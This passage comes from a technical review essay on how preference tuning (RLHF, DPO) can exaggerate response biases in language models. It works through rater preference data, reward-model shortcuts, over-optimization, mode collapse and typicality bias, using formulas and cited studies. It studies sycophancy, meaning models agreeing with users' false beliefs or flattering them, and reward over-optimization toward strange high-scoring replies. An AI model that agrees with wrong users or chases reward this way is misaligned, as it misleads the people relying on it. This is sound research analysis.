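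Stronger optimization can reverse this. At β = 0.1, the same raters would push agreement from 50% to 98%, because the model could drop the groveling answers and keep the tactful ones. Stronger optimization can also reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few correcting answers score higher still. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, and every correcting answer scores 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 2. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 72% at β = 1 but falls below 1% at β = 0.1, because the model learns to write the rare corrections that score 2. At the values of β that developers use, the highest-scoring answers of each kind can matter more than which kind raters prefer on average.

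### A penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to prevent the increase. When the user holds a false belief, developers would subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees:

penalty = β × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. With only two possible answers, the penalty equals log(p / (1 − p)), the same reward that the raters' taste added. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the penalty is 0.20. With this penalty, the model agrees as often as it did before training, and the paper proves that no other way of preventing the increase stays closer to the ordinary tuned model.

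The researchers did not test this penalty in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under strong optimization might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Using the same method against self-flattery would require a detector for flattering answers, and it would not remove any bias that the base model had already learned from people.

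### Do raters favor agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

A newer and more detailed analysis finds a weaker pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on replies from competing models, and in Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four replies. An AI grader placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. (In checks against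 human judgments, the grader's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched about 92% of the time.)

The table compares the reply raters preferred with the one they rejected. Each gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
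| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Wins for the more agreeable reply, ignoring ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A 59% preference would be more than enough to cause exaggeration. In the two-answer formula with β = 0.1, a model that initially gave the preferred answer 50% of the time would give it about 97% of the time after training. Even a 52% preference would raise the rate to roughly 70%.

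But much of this preference reflects the quality that raters are supposed to judge, rather than a taste unrelated to it. When the user is right, the more agreeable reply is usually the better one, and the gaps in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a larger gap for the invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer flattery. They add that a model could still overgeneralize from justified agreement and associate agreeing with reward even when the user is wrong.

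Chatbot Arena's result may reflect who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that agree with it. Arena voters rate replies to their own questions, which fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, prompts and models, so comparing them doesn't properly test it.

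### Do raters favor flattery and confidence?

People seem to like replies that take their side. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. One experiment used hypothetical situations and the other live conversations.

People's liking for flattery seems to have a limit. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to someone describing a conflict at work or in their personal life. The replies ranged across five levels, from critical to gushing. Trust in the AI and ratings of its competence rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the replies became more flattering. Perceived warmth mostly peaked at mild support too, but it rose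 again for gushing replies to conflicts in personal relationships.

The two findings are compatible if people prefer some support to none but dislike too much of it. Strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, so in that case it would push a model toward giving mild support nearly every time rather than toward unlimited flattery. Yu and Rau asked for ratings of trust, competence and warmth rather than a choice between replies, so the level of support people like most could be different in an actual preference dataset.

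The evidence on confidence is also mixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters were less likely to see errors in more assertive answers, and warns that training on such judgments could make models more assertive as a side effect. But raters may have seen fewer errors because assertive answers are better on average.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters slightly disfavored words that express strong certainty, which appeared in 2.72% of the replies they chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements somewhat more often than emphatic ones. But the paper also describes raters as biased against uncertainty, so they may dislike hedging without liking emphasis.

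These tastes don't correspond closely to the three response biases. A preference for replies that support the user can explain sycophancy but, as discussed earlier, it can't explain acquiescence, which tuned models mostly don't show anyway. If raters prefer plain statements to emphatic ones, their tastes also give little reason to expect more "strongly agree" answers.

Raters' liking for warm and supportive replies is the obvious candidate for explaining social desirability bias, but flattering the user and describing oneself in flattering terms are different behaviors. Even the forms of sycophancy that look most alike may not occur together, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreeing with users and praising them are separate behaviors in language models. None of these studies tested whether raters prefer a chatbot that calls itself calm, kind and hardworking.

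### Are the ratings real preferences?

Whether magnifying the majority's choice counts as exaggeration depends on why raters disagree. According to Slocum and colleagues, raters in HH-RLHF disagreed with each other 37% of the time. If every comparison split the same way, about 75% of raters would choose the more popular answer, and training at β = 0.1 would make the model give that answer almost every time. Training would then suppress a minority view if the other 25% had real reasons for their choice, but would correct mistakes if they had merely misread the replies. Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in this dataset to random error.

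Random error also dilutes raters' tastes. Suppose 60% of raters favor warm answers, but half of the recorded choices are random. The data will then show a 55% preference for warm answers, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model will give warm answers 88% of the time instead of 98%. That is still a large exaggeration, so noise on this scale weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference. They compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 36% of cases.

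The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given identical replies very different scores. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them. One person had rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because all 44 cases involved inconsistent scores, they don't show how often raters have no real opinion overall.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless or unsettled ratings can therefore be biased in one direction, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. The bias here was toward leniency about harm, so these results don't show whether similar errors favor flattering answers.

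Working conditions could also give raters a shared preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In one of their illustrations, 20% of the choices come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply. This raises the overall preference for that reply from 50% to 53%. A model trained at β = 0.1 would then give the comforting reply about 77% of the time, according to the two-answer formula.

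Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce that 3-point shift. The proposal is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence of such a shift among people who rate chatbot replies. They propose checking whether preferences drift over a work session or as raters see more distressing material.

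### From chat replies to questionnaire answers

The formulas describe what happens to the kinds of answers that raters compared. But raters who compare chat replies don't judge whether a model should answer 4 or 5 to "I keep my cool", so any effect on that answer must come from how the model generalizes. Training might change the answer by giving the assistant a consistent character. If raters reward warm and patient replies, the model may learn to play a warm and patient assistant, then fill in the questionnaire as that character would.

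That account is plausible, but one earlier result doesn't fit it well. Song and colleagues found that tuning raised models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness and concern for others, but on average left these traits unchanged when models chose among replies to realistic requests for advice. If the change came from raters' tastes in conversation, it should be at least as clear in the advice task, which is more like conversation. But the replies in that study differed in the values they expressed, not in how much they flattered the user, so the result is evidence against a simple transfer of tastes but doesn't rule it out.

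Researchers could test the effect of rater taste directly by tuning two copies of the same base model on nearly identical comparisons. They would leave the raters' preference for warm replies in one copy's data and balance it out in the other's. Both copies would then answer the same questionnaire. If only the first copy gave more flattering answers than the base model, rater taste would be the likely cause.

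### How close does training get to the theory?

The formulas also assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, developers have limited data and stop training after a certain number of steps. A prediction of 99.9999% therefore describes where training is heading, and a real model may stop well short of it.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that prioritized its opposite. The table shows the average difference in how often the two copies agreed with users when they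 shouldn't have:

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, the difference had the expected sign for all 20 values. When the researchers used randomly chosen values instead, the differences went in both directions. Training magnified the judges' lean, and the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped.

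But after 1,000 steps the rates were only 39.9% and 36.9%, so emphasizing the value multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.13. In the two-answer formula, a 55% taste at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. The comparison is loose, because the study doesn't report the judges' lean as a share of comparisons and the judges also scored other qualities. Still, the values were selected to produce a large effect, so the small result is a reason not to treat the theoretical figures as forecasts.

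## Does the reward model add preferences of its own?

Reward models favor some features of text more than people do, including jargon and vague wording. The evidence on flattery is less clear. In the one direct comparison below that covers it, ordinary reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, while chatbots acting as judges chose them far more often. Added preferences are therefore a more plausible explanation for exaggerated biases in models that learned from AI judgments than in those that learned from human ones. None of the studies below tests whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the tuned model's questionnaire answers.

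The reward model may score a feature higher than the raters' choices justify, rather than just passing on a preference the raters have. It might have learned a shortcut, such as rewarding technical terms because good answers in its training data often contained them. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model, so it could also inherit a bias from that model. Or its scores may be unreliable for answers unlike those the raters compared.

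The two-answer formula can include this extra preference. If "error" is how much the reward model overstates raters' preference for A over B, in reward points, then

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × e^(error/β)

At β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the reward model's score multiplies the odds by about 7.4, the same as a real 55% preference among raters. The tuned model would look identical in both cases, so researchers have to compare the reward model's scores with people's choices on the same answers to distinguish the two.

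To produce a response bias, the errors also have to mostly favor the same answer. If the error is +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, a model that started at 50% will give answer A 88% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second. Its average is still 50%, so it has no overall bias, but its answers to each prompt vary less.

### Agreeing and correcting replies

Shapira and colleagues measured what public reward models prefer when a user is wrong. They turned factual questions from datasets such as TriviaQA into prompts in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, 64 with an instruction to endorse the user's mistake and 64 with an instruction to correct it.

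The agreeing replies had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model. These questions have known answers, so a reward model that reliably rewarded accuracy would favor the agreeing reply on almost none of them.

Next, the researchers had a language model write N replies to each prompt without telling it to agree or disagree, and kept the reply with the highest reward score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Some of this pattern follows from the test's design, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the replies. But they sorted the prompts using replies from a different model, so the result shows that the preference carries over to replies written without such instructions.

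They also found that a model tuned with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned counterpart across all the prompts, even though correction scored higher on most of them. This can happen because the average score determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

Nobody asked people to judge these replies, so the experiment can't show whether the reward models favored agreement more than their raters would have. The scores would be the same whether raters would also have preferred agreement on 35% of the prompts, or would have preferred it on only 10% and the reward models added the rest. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from the preference data rather than from a failure of reward modeling. But their theory assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' choices fairly accurately, and the experiment doesn't test this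 assumption.

### Reward models and people on the same replies

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For example, the sycophantic version of a reply about exercise begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Because rewriting can change a reply in other ways, they compared each exaggerated version with a second rewrite that toned the feature down again.

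Three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies per feature, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and trained on the same public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50% of pairs and chose the exaggerated reply much more often than people did.

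On the sycophancy pairs, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people 40.6% of the time but didn't choose the sycophantic reply more often than people did overall, and may have chosen it slightly less often. Their errors went in both directions. For comparison, two judges who each picked the sycophantic reply at random half the time would disagree on 50% of pairs. By the argument above, errors like these could reduce variety without making a model more sycophantic.

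An attempt to correct the reward models supports this. The researchers trained them further on pairs in which the rejected reply had an exaggerated feature. This brought the models' choices much closer to people's for vagueness, but raised disagreement from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which makes sense if the models had no excess preference for sycophancy to remove.

Jargon is the best example of a learned shortcut. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, it was the preferred reply 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight imbalance into a much stronger preference. Across all five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the difference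 in sign matters more than the ratio, since the models favored features that people slightly disfavored.

Two details of the design may inflate these gaps. People could call a pair a tie, which the paper's formula counts as not preferring the exaggerated reply, but a reward model almost never gives two replies exactly the same score. The preferences in the training data also came from different judges than the people in the test, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement between the two groups.

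### When a chatbot is the judge

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the replies. These chatbots preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If developers use a chatbot's judgments in place of human ones to train a new model, the training can favor sycophancy even when no human rater does.

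The instructions developers give such a judge can add to the problem. In the training experiment described in the previous section, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used judges that followed grading rules written by Claude Opus for each value, such as supportiveness. The request for these rules didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

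Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.0 points compared with a neutral judge, and emphasizing their opposites lowered it by 1.0. The researchers chose the values from 3,602 candidates for their likely effect, so the experiment shows that emphasizing certain values can increase inappropriate agreement, but it doesn't show how often developers cause this by accident.

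### Leanings inherited from the language model

Some of a reward model's preferences predate its training on raters' choices. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading public reward models to score every entry in the models' vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

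Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The same pattern appeared in small Llama and Gemma base models, so it existed before any tuning.

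To see whether preference data would remove the lean, the researchers trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two families. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

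A reward model that inherits a lean from the base model could exaggerate a bias that the base model learned from people, because the bias would affect both the starting odds and the reward. Suppose a base model gives the flattering answer to an item 70% of the time, and raters don't care which answer it gives. A reward model built from the same base model might still favor the flattering answer by 0.1 reward points. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would then give that answer about 86% of the time.

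The available results don't fully fit this account. Qwen-based reward models favored relationship words even more than Gemma-based ones did, so we might expect tuning to raise benevolence scores most in Qwen models. But Song and colleagues found almost no increase for Qwen2.5-7B and large increases for both Gemma models. This is weak evidence against the account, since the companies may have used quite different reward models from the public ones, or tuned their models in other ways.

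The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also compared the ten reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, such as sliced bread and bike lanes. The users' ranking and a reward model's ranking put a random pair in the same order about 64% of the time (an average rank correlation of 0.29), while the rankings of two reward models did so about 78% of the time (a correlation of 0.55). The universe came first in the users' ranking, but "unconditional love" came first for five of the ten reward models.

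So the reward models share preferences that these users lack, but this doesn't show that the models' preferences go beyond those of their own raters. EloEverything's users didn't make the choices that trained the reward models, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. The shared preferences could come from raters, since several of the reward models come from the same developers.

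The reward models also tended to score common words higher, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, which is harder to attribute to raters. This effect was significant in only two of the ten models for the question about the best thing ever, but in eight for the question about the worst. The researchers suggest that it comes from the language model, which learned to assign common words higher probability.

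### Scoring answers to a survey

A brief search found only one study that uses reward models to score questionnaire answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each answer option for 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the South with less formal education. Chapala and colleagues found a lean toward approved answers, which in their American survey were also the more left-leaning ones. One wouldn't expect these reward models to match this group best if they were the source of that lean.

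The match may arise only because the reward models give all the options similar scores. Similar scores produce an even spread of percentages, which will look closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The study also used older reward models and didn't measure social desirability, acquiescence or extremity.

A similar method could measure all three. Researchers could have a reward model score each possible answer, "1" to "5", to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then convert the scores into percentages and an average answer for each item. The formulas for trait and bias given earlier would separate flattering answers from yes-saying, and the percentages for "1" and "5" would show any preference for end points. Raters would need to compare the same answers. If raters were split evenly between "3" and "5" as a chatbot's reply to "I keep my cool", but the reward model's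 scores implied a 60% preference for "5", the model would be adding a preference of its own.

### When the score rises and approval falls

Small errors in a reward model can become serious when training pushes hard for high scores. In over-optimization, the reward score keeps rising while people's approval of the replies first rises and then falls. Suppose, for example, that 49.5% of a model's replies are good, 49.5% are poor and 1% are strange. People approve only of the good replies. The reward model scores good replies 1 and poor ones 0, but mistakenly scores strange ones 2. The table shows what happens when the highest-scoring of N replies is selected.

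| Replies to choose from (N) | Average score of the winner | Winners people approve of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 400 | 1.98 | 2% |

Selecting replies by their reward model score helps at first, because it mostly removes poor replies. With heavier selection, the chosen replies are increasingly strange ones that score highly. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect when β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, is small.

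In 2020, OpenAI researchers training models to summarize text reported that people liked the summaries more at first, then less as optimization against the reward model continued. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized against those smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

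In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies with an algorithm that swaps one piece of a reply at a time to raise its score. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", a top-scoring reply included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one ended with "This famous response WINS!" The researchers didn't ask people to rate these replies, but it is hard to imagine many raters choosing them.

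Over-optimization is a less natural explanation for questionnaire answers, because an item with five fixed options leaves no room for strange new responses. The effect would have to be indirect. For example, training on long replies might push the model into an exaggeratedly cheerful character, which would then affect its questionnaire answers. Shapira et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. both found that sycophancy changed as optimization increased, but neither tracked human approval at the same time, so their results aren't evidence of over-optimization.

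### What a comparison with DPO would show

Researchers could test this explanation by tuning two copies of a base model on the same human comparisons, one with RLHF and one with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and giving both the same questionnaire. If both copies exaggerated a bias equally, the cause would probably not be a fault specific to separate reward models.

The usual reply is that DPO also has a reward model, an implicit one based on the probability ratio given earlier. DPO fits this implicit reward to the same limited set of comparisons, so it can learn the same shortcuts as a separate reward model. For example, if jargon appears slightly more often in preferred replies, DPO can learn to favor jargon.

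Christian and colleagues (2026) show that implicit rewards can carry values. They treated Llama as if it were a tuned version of Gemma and calculated the reward that would turn one into the other. They gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use, because the raw ratio of the models' probabilities is often extreme for words that both are very unlikely to use. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, this reward was higher for "freedom" than for "love", the same difference as in the separate reward models. But neither family is a tuned version of the other, so the result doesn't show that DPO makes the same errors as RLHF.

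Inherited preferences may also work differently under DPO. At the start of training, the tuned model is identical to the starting model, so the implicit reward favors no answer over any other. It can develop preferences only from the training comparisons and how the model generalizes from them. By contrast, a separate reward model can still show preferences inherited from the language model it was built from if there is too little preference data to remove them.

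Another difference is that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. In RLHF the model keeps writing new ones, and any that the reward model scores too highly become more common. The comparison would therefore separate some causes better than others:

| Possible cause of exaggeration | Expected under RLHF | Expected under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own taste | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut learned from the comparisons | Yes | Yes |
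| Lean inherited from the language model | Yes | Possibly |
| High scores for strange new answers | Yes | Much less |

If both copies exaggerated equally, that would be evidence mainly against the last of these causes. Rater taste and learned shortcuts could still explain the exaggeration. If the RLHF copy exaggerated more, the result would be ambiguous unless both copies had moved equally far from the base model, because RLHF might have optimized harder. None of the studies in this section made this comparison, though a stage-by-stage study discussed later includes DPO.

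## Is it mode collapse?

Mode collapse explains why many tuned models give nearly the same answer every time, but it can exaggerate a bias only where the base model already favored the biased answer. There is strong evidence that tuning reduces variety, and much of this loss happens during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning starts. There is also good evidence that tuning changes which answers a model favors, which collapse alone would not do.

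### Sharpening a preference or adding one

In its simplest form, the mode-collapse explanation holds that tuning only sharpens the preferences the base model already had. Mathematically, training raises the probability of each answer to a power k greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

tuned probability of an answer = (its base probability)^k / (sum of all the base probabilities, each raised to the power k)

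With k = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sharpening therefore favors the most popular answer, wherever it is on the scale. A bias toward flattering answers would instead favor one direction on the scale. For example, training might multiply the odds of each answer against the one below it by e, or about 2.7.

The table applies both changes to an item such as "I keep my cool", where higher answers are more flattering.

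| Answer | Base model | Sharpened (k = 4) | Rewarded for higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 34% | 12% |
| 4 | 35% | 62% | 39% |
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 46% |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| End-point answers | 20% | 2% | 46% |
| Standard deviation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Sharpening and the directional reward both make the answers less varied, so the drop in variability that Han and colleagues found after tuning is consistent with either. The averages distinguish them better. Sharpening can't raise the average on this item above 4, however large k is, because 4 is the base model's most likely answer and 3 always stays more likely than 5. The directional reward raises the average to 4.3. The two also have opposite effects on end-point answers.

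Sharpening does produce extreme answers when the base model's most likely answer is an end point. If the base probabilities are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35%, the same k raises the share of end-point answers from 40% to 61% and the average from 3.8 to 4.5. A researcher who saw only those averages could easily mistake the increase for a tendency to flatter.

Items where the base model favors an unflattering answer are a better test. If we reverse the base probabilities in the table, so that 2 is the most likely answer, sharpening lowers the average from 2.6 to 2.4, while the directional reward raises it to 3.8. The questionnaire averages that Han and colleagues and Song and colleagues report combine both kinds of item, so they can't distinguish sharpening from a directional reward.

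Another test would be to lower the base model's temperature until its answers vary as little as the tuned model's. When the answer is a single number, this is the same as sharpening, and a temperature of 0.25 corresponds to k = 4. Any remaining difference between the two models' average answers would have to come from something other than sharpening.

One result described earlier contradicts pure sharpening. In the questions about allowing and forbidding, the Llama 2 base models leaned strongly toward "yes", but their chat versions hardly leaned either way. Sharpening would normally have strengthened that lean. With k = 4, for example, an 80% chance of "yes" becomes 99.6%.

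### How collapsed are tuned models on surveys?

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the most direct survey evidence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They had GPT-4o answer American opinion questions as invented people, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran the same prompt 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 combinations, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time in 80. Real people who share these six traits disagree with each other much more often.

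The researchers also asked GPT-4o to estimate what percentage of the public would choose each answer. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. The error was 0.22 for these estimates and 0.46 for the combined answers of 100 invented people. The tuned model can therefore still produce a fairly realistic spread of opinion when prompted for one, even though its individual answers don't show that spread. Like the repetitive model described earlier, it can seem to exaggerate the majority's lean if researchers look only at those answers.

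A collapsed model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is written. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details across prompts. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spacing, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. A researcher who uses one fixed prompt could therefore take a slight preference for the first option to be a strong response bias.

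To compare base and tuned models, the researchers asked them to answer at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average error over five such tasks rose after tuning in all three families they tested:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For comparison, choosing every option equally often on these tasks gives an average error of 0.18, and always choosing the most likely option gives 0.54. The tuned Qwen model had therefore collapsed completely. The base models did no better than the first strategy, so they may have ignored the requested probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that tuning removes variety, but weak evidence that base models can produce the right amount of it.

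### Do the favorites stay the same?

Sharpening preserves the ranking of the answers, so the base model's most likely answer should also be the tuned model's. Binz and colleagues tested a similar prediction with Psych-201, their collection of about 26 million responses from behavioral experiments.

Their main measure is based on the probability that a model gives to each participant's actual choice, so it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 60% of people choose A, and the base model gives A the same probability. Sharpening with k = 4 raises the model's probability to 84%, which increases the average penalty from 0.67 to 0.83 even though A is still the more likely choice. Collapse alone could therefore have caused the small loss of predictive accuracy described earlier, which was slightly larger for reasoning models (an average effect size of 0.14).

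To check this, the researchers counted how often each model's most probable option was the one the participant chose, in experiments with a fixed set of choices. In the example, the base and sharpened models would both match 60% of the time. In the real data, the tuned models matched less often than their base models, so tuning must have changed which option was most probable in some cases. Binz and colleagues conclude that more deterministic output can't be the only cause of the worse predictions.

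The check doesn't show how much of the loss comes from collapse and how much from changed favorites. It also doesn't show whether the new favorites are more flattering, because Psych-201 consists mostly of tasks such as gambles, learning games and judgments about words.

The gap between base and tuned versions has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average effect size was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effects are still small, but they grew while the base models got better at predicting people. Either stronger sharpening or more changes in the favored answer could explain the trend.

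### A taste for familiar text

In the two-answer formula given earlier, the tuned model keeps the base model's probabilities (k = 1) if raters have no preference. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that k rises above 1 because raters prefer familiar text. The paper calls this typicality bias and links it to psychological research showing that people are more inclined to like and believe what is familiar or easy to process.

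In their model, the reward for an answer is

quality + t × log(its base probability)

where t is the strength of the raters' taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the exact solution for preference tuning gives, for answers of equal quality,

k = 1 + t / β

At β = 0.1, a t of only 0.3 gives the k of 4 used in the table.

To estimate t, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness scores and tested whether raters found the reply with the higher base probability more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

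At β = 0.1, those estimates would imply a k of about 7, but that is probably far too high for ordinary replies. The estimates use the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula for k needs the log probability of the whole reply. In a 200-token reply, the total is 200 times the average, so the matching value of t is about 0.003 and k is only 1.03. For a one-token answer such as "4", the two measures are identical, so k could be as high as 7. But HelpSteer's raters judged full replies, and their taste may differ when they compare numbers on a questionnaire.

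The direction of the bias is better supported than its size. In four other preference datasets, one of them labeled by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred reply had the higher probability under the base model 54 to 62% of the time. Even in HelpSteer, some of the effect may reflect quality, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and familiar wording can be clearer.

Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, makes mode collapse harder to separate from a preference for flattering answers. If a base model favors flattering answers because it learned from people who flatter themselves, raters who prefer familiar text will strengthen that tendency even if they don't care about flattery. But on items where the base model favors an unflattering answer, the same raters would make the tuned model less flattering.

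### Adding variety back

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines two terms. The cross-entropy term discourages answers that the starting model found unlikely, and the entropy term rewards variety. Standard training gives both terms the weight β, so loosening the tie to the starting model also weakens the reward for variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety a separate weight, w, and maximizes

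average reward + w × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The solution raises each probability in the standard solution to the power β/w and rescales the results. When w is larger than β, this power is less than 1, which counteracts the sharpening. In the earlier two-answer example, a 55% preference among raters became an 88% share of the model's answers at β = 0.1. Setting w to 0.2 lowers that share to 73%, and setting it to 1 lowers it to 55%, matching the raters.

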